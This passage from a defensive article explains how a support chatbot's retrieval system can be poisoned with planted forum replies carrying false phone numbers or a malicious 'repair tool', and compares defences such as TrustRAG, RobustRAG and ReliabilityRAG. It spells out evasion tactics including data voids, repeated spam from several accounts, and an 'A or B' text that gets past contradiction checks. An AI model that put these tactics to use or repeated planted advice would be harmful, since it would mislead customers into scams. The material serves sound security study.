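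| Share of passages planted | No defence | RobustRAG | TrustRAG, grouping only | TrustRAG, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 73% | 27% | 50% | 9% |
| 40% | 93% | 46% | 2% | 1% |
| 60% | 97% | 63% | 3% | 1% |
| 80% | 98% | 75% | 19% | 1% |
| 100% | 98% | 83% | 6% | 2% |

In the bottom row, the full system answered a surprisingly high 83% of the questions correctly, even though every passage was planted. The passages can hardly have supplied the correct answers, so most of those answers must have come from the model's training. The same model answered 70% correctly without any retrieval.

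That knowledge won't help Halden with a new fault, and the model might even reject the correct fix because it conflicts with older manuals on red lights.

When nobody attacked, the grouping stage lowered accuracy from 71% to 65% on Natural Questions and raised it from 79% to 81% on MS MARCO. But if staff on Halden's forum publish three similar notices with the real support number, those honest passages could also form a tight group, and TrustRAG may discard all three.

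Zhou and colleagues also tried planted texts that varied in style and reasoning. With Mistral NeMo and only planted passages, attack success rose from 1% to a still low 8%. But the attacker didn't tune the texts to escape the grouping. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) objects that real attackers would imitate honest passages, so their texts would not form a separate group.

### One answer per passage

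TrustRAG's grouping treats close resemblance between passages as a warning sign, whereas RobustRAG, the defence in the third column of the table above, treats agreement as evidence. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) has the model answer the question separately from each passage or small group of passages. A planted passage can then spoil only the answer it was used to produce.

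The remaining problem is how to combine the answers, since "Everest" and "the highest mountain is Mount Everest" are the same answer in different words. One version of RobustRAG extracts the keywords from each answer and counts every keyword at most once per answer. It keeps those with a count of at least

$$\mu=\min(\alpha n,\ \beta)$$

where $n$ is the number of answers other than "I don't know", and the operator sets $\alpha$ (between 0 and 1) and $\beta$ (a whole number). The model then answers the question from the surviving keywords alone. Another version combines the answers as the model writes them, by adding up the probabilities that the separate passages give to each possible next token. No passage can contribute more than 1 to any token's total.

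The guarantee is easiest to see when each retrieved passage counts as one vote on a multiple-choice question. Planted passages push out the lowest-ranked honest ones, so if $k'$ of the $k$ retrieved passages are planted, $k-k'$ honest ones remain. If the leading answer among these is more than $k'$ votes ahead of the next, the planted passages can't change the winner, whatever they contain. This holds even if the attacker knows every detail of the defence.

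Suppose every honest passage that answers the question agrees.

| Passages | Planted | Honest passages with the answer | Vote | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 7 | 7–3 | Honest |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 2–3 | Planted |
| 10 | 3 | 2 | 2–3 | Planted |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0–1 | Planted |

In the top row, seven honest votes beat three planted ones. If the honest votes had split five to two, the leading answer would be only three votes ahead, and the planted passages could force a tie. The third row also has seven honest passages, but five of them don't answer the question, which may be the most typical case. Shen and colleagues collected Google results for three question sets and found that only 19–31% of the retrieved texts contained the correct answer word for word. At 26%, seven honest passages would supply fewer than two votes on average.

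On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly without an attack. It could guarantee a correct answer under attack for 38% of the questions. The main tests allowed for one planted passage among ten. An operator can calculate such figures in advance on questions with known answers, but the number of planted passages is unknown when a customer asks a question. The guarantee also doesn't cover honest mistakes in the retrieved passages.

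### Why data voids and repeated spam defeat voting

The last row of the table is a data void, such as Halden's discontinued router. One planted reply determines the output because no other passage gives an answer. RobustRAG's threshold $\mu$ doesn't help, since it falls when few passages give an answer. With only one answer, $\mu$ is at most 1, so everything in that answer passes. Xiang and colleagues don't claim to protect such questions. They argue that even a person couldn't answer reliably from passages in which malicious texts outnumber useful ones.

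Halden could have the bot repeat a claim only when it appears on a staff page or in posts by two different customers. A single planted reply would then be rejected even if nothing else answered the question, and the bot would say it didn't know. Staff pages need the exception because they may be the only correct source. In the original red-light example, only the official page had the correct fix, so a simple vote among the three passages could have discarded it.

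Repeated spam gets past this rule, because one person can post the same false number from three accounts. Limiting each account to one vote helps little when accounts are free. Counting one vote per claim is no better, because the honest passages that agree on the real number would also count as one vote. Halden would need to know which posts come from the same person.

### Looking for contradictions

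ReliabilityRAG also has the model answer from each passage separately, but instead of reducing the answers to keywords, it has a second, smaller model check every pair of answers for contradictions. The system then finds the largest set of passages whose answers don't contradict each other and gives those passages to the main model in full. If two sets are equally large, it prefers the one with higher-ranked passages.

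If three of five passages give Halden's real number and two give a false one, the three form the largest set. If two passages give each number, the set with the top-ranked passage wins. This tiebreak makes sense for web search, where a high rank is hard to get. In Halden's index, rank only measures similarity to the question, and the attacker wrote the planted reply to rank first. Halden would do better to rank passages by who wrote them.

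The table shows the share of correct answers on 100 RealtimeQA questions with GPT-4o-mini and one false passage among ten.

| Method | No attack | False passage ranked first | False passage ranked tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 77% | 45% | 55% |
| RobustRAG | 71% | 67% | 68% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 76% | 70% | 76% |

Keeping whole passages helped most with long answers. In a test of writing short biographies with no attack, Llama 3.2 3B scored 73 out of 100 both with ReliabilityRAG and with no defence, but only 56 with RobustRAG's keywords. Keywords would probably make a support bot's answers worse too, because it has to give instructions in order. With Mistral 7B, ReliabilityRAG raised the typical time per question from 0.17 to 0.61 seconds.

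With a perfect contradiction checker, the largest set would be exactly the honest passages whenever they were in the majority. For an imperfect checker, Shen and colleagues prove only that the chance of choosing a planted passage falls exponentially as the number of passages grows, provided that at most a fifth of the passages are planted and the checker's error rates stay within certain limits. In simulations with ten passages, the defence worked with up to about three planted ones.

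The proof assumes that the checker's mistakes on different pairs are independent, but a planted text that fools the checker once may well fool it every time. A more serious problem for Halden is that the reply recommending the "repair tool" doesn't contradict the other passages. One customer says a restart helped for a day and another recommends a tool. Both could be true, so the planted reply can stay in the largest set. A keyword vote with a threshold of two would have removed it because only one passage mentions the tool.

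One test also raises doubts about how much the contradictions contribute. The researchers reversed the checker's verdicts at random half the time, so the verdicts carried no useful information. Mistral 7B still got 51% right when the malicious passage ranked tenth, compared with 12% for a system with no defence. Some of the protection must therefore come from something else, perhaps from giving the final model fewer passages and favouring the higher-ranked ones.

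For larger numbers of passages, ReliabilityRAG draws many small sets at random, answers from each and looks for contradictions among those answers. Passages with more weight have a better chance of selection. If planted passages hold 10% of the weight, a set of two is clean with probability 0.9² = 0.81. With 20 sets, the chance that fewer than half are clean is at most

$$e^{-2\times 20\times(0.81-0.5)^2}\approx 2\%$$

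If planted passages hold 30% of the weight, the probability of a clean set drops to 0.49 and the guarantee no longer holds. The weights could come from Halden's own records, with staff pages given the most weight.

Shen and colleagues tested this version against an attacker who knew about the contradiction check. The malicious passage contained an instruction to answer "A or B", where A was correct and B was false, because the checker rarely detects a conflict between A and "A or B". When the passage was ranked first, it entered the chosen set for 72% of questions instead of 61%. Accuracy didn't fall, since the final model usually picked A. An attacker who wants to add a tool to a correct answer could accept this compromise more easily.

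All four of these defences come from studies that used models from 2024 or earlier, so their success rates may differ on current ones.

### Keeping the model from obeying retrieved text

Some planted texts contain injected commands. Developers can train a model to ignore these commands by showing it retrieved text that contains one and rewarding answers that don't follow it. StruQ, a 2024 method, puts instructions and data in separate parts of the prompt and trains the model to follow only the instructions. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, consider such training useful but say it gives no guarantee. They propose designing the system so that text from strangers can't trigger harmful actions, even if the model follows a command in it.

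In one design, the model commits to a plan before it reads anything untrusted. If a user asks an assistant to email today's schedule to their boss, the assistant plans to read the calendar and send one email to the boss's address. A command hidden in a calendar entry can't change that plan, for example by adding a second email, but it can change the email's contents.

Their customer-service example is a furniture shop's chatbot that answers questions with RAG and can also file returns or cancel orders. They rate the risk from retrieved text as low because they assume the chatbot can't look up product reviews. The text it can retrieve is internal, so the company could presumably find out which employee had planted a command. Halden's forum is much more like the reviews they left out.

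A strict version of the chatbot only chooses from a list of approved requests, such as showing a link to the customer's last order. If Halden's bot could only choose among answers written by staff, injected commands and harmful advice on the forum couldn't affect it, but it also couldn't answer anything staff hadn't foreseen.

Their design for product reviews is more flexible. A separate model reads each review and can report only fixed categories, such as "good price" or "easy to use", and ordinary software adds up the results. Halden could have a model read each forum reply and fill in a form that records the router model, the fault, and whether a restart helped. The form would have no field for a phone number or the name of a tool. The bot could then say that 40 customers had reported a red light since the update, but it couldn't pass on a new fix that one of them had found.

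Without such a form, separating commands from data does little against harmful advice, because a bot can repeat a forum reply's recommendation without following any command in the reply. The 2025 and 2026 models that Chen and colleagues tested almost never followed hidden commands but accepted false evidence far more often.

### Phone numbers and downloads from a fixed list

The safest way to keep the bot's phone numbers, links and downloads official is to have the model write a placeholder for each one and have ordinary software fill it in from a fixed list. A final check can then remove any phone number, link or download in the finished answer that isn't on the list. Bagmar and Saraf used package checks to protect coding agents in a similar way.

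Suppose this check misses one false number in 50. The chance that the bot passes on the harmful advice falls from 0.5 to 0.01, and the expected number of victims becomes

$$10{,}000 \times 0.5 \times 0.8 \times 0.3 \times 0.01 \times 0.1 = 1.2$$

Unlike voting, this works in a data void and against any number of planted replies, because the bot doesn't need any honest passages. It is less effective against the repair tool, because if the answer mentions the tool without a link, the customer may search for the name and find the attacker's site. Halden would also need a list of approved programs, and the check would have to recognise program names in ordinary prose.

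For advice that no list can cover, the bot can show where each claim came from. *TrustRAG* (2025), a different system from Zhou and colleagues' defence of the same name, matches individual sentences in an answer to their sources. Halden's bot could note beside the sentence that the advice came from a customer who joined yesterday and that staff haven't checked it. The customer would then see what a reader of the thread could see, without having to click a link. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that attribution leaves the reader to check the sources, and that attackers can write new reviews to suit the way the system cites them.

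A chatbot can refer risky steps to a person. In a medical example by the same researchers, the chatbot asks a doctor when its database has no suitable answer. Halden could require an employee's approval before the bot tells anyone to install a program, pay money or allow remote access. If 500 of the 10,000 answers contained such a step and each took five minutes to check, the checks would take about 42 hours. But many customers would get the same recommendation. If the 500 answers contained only 20 different recommendations, checking each one once would take 100 minutes. A smaller workload is also safer, because tired or overloaded people approve things they shouldn't.

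### Tracing a bad answer to its passage

When a customer reports a false number, staff can search the stored passages for it. Bad advice is harder to search for if the bot has rephrased it. In that case, staff can remove the passages the model received for that answer one at a time, asking the question again after each removal. If removing a passage makes the advice disappear, that passage was probably responsible. Staff should repeat each test a few times, since the bot's answers vary.

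This method fails if the attacker planted more than one copy. If two of three passages are planted replies, removing either one leaves the other, and the bot gives the same answer, so neither reply appears responsible. Staff would have to try removing combinations of passages, and the number of combinations grows from a few for three passages to more than 1,000 for ten. Answering from each passage separately avoids this problem, because ten runs show the answer that each of ten passages produces on its own. A bot that uses RobustRAG or ReliabilityRAG in this way already does those runs and only needs to save the results.

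Tracing can protect later customers, though not the one who complained. Suppose the planted reply is in the index and a complaint arrives after 2,000 of the 10,000 customers have asked. If staff delete the passage at once, the expected number of victims falls from 150 to 30.

### Defences against the five steps

Halden can combine these defences, but their success rates don't simply multiply. Suppose a filter and a vote each miss 20% of planted replies. If their failures were independent, 4% would get past both. But suppose that 10% of attacks target data voids in which both always fail, and that their other failures are independent. Each then misses one in nine of the remaining attacks, and the share that gets past both is

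$$0.1+0.9\times\left(\tfrac{1}{9}\right)^2\approx 11\%$$

A fixed list of phone numbers is a better partner for either of them, since it doesn't depend on the retrieved passages.

In the table below, "measured" means someone has tested the defence's effect on attacks, nearly always in a laboratory. "Argued" means the defence is supported by reasoning or by invented numbers like Halden's.

| Defence | Step it acts on | Evidence | Main weakness |
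|---|---|---|---|
| Holding new posts back | The post stays up until the crawler visits | Argued | Replies that nobody recognises as false |
| Indexing only approved sources | The crawler adds it to the index | Argued | Mistaken approvals, loss of early reports |
| Official notices in customers' words | The retriever returns it | Measured | Planted texts that call the notices outdated |
| Adding keyword search | The retriever returns it | Measured | Texts written for both kinds of search |
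| Word-density filter | The bot repeats the advice | Measured on PoisonedRAG only | Other writing styles, short honest answers |
| TrustRAG (Zhou and colleagues) | The bot repeats the advice | Measured, including varied planted texts | Facts the model doesn't already know |
| RobustRAG | The bot repeats the advice | Measured, and proved for a limited number of planted passages | Data voids, repeated spam |
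| ReliabilityRAG | The bot repeats the advice | Measured, including one informed attacker, and proved under assumptions | Advice that contradicts nothing |
| Training against injected commands | The bot repeats the advice | Measured for commands | Harmful advice |
| Fixed list of contacts and downloads | The bot repeats the advice | Argued for support bots, measured for coding agents | Tools mentioned only by name |
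| Employee approval of risky steps | The bot repeats the advice | Argued | Delay, tired reviewers |
| Source notes beside each claim | The customer follows the advice | Argued | Customers who ignore them |
| Tracing and deletion | The retriever returns it to later customers | Argued | Customers who asked before the first complaint |
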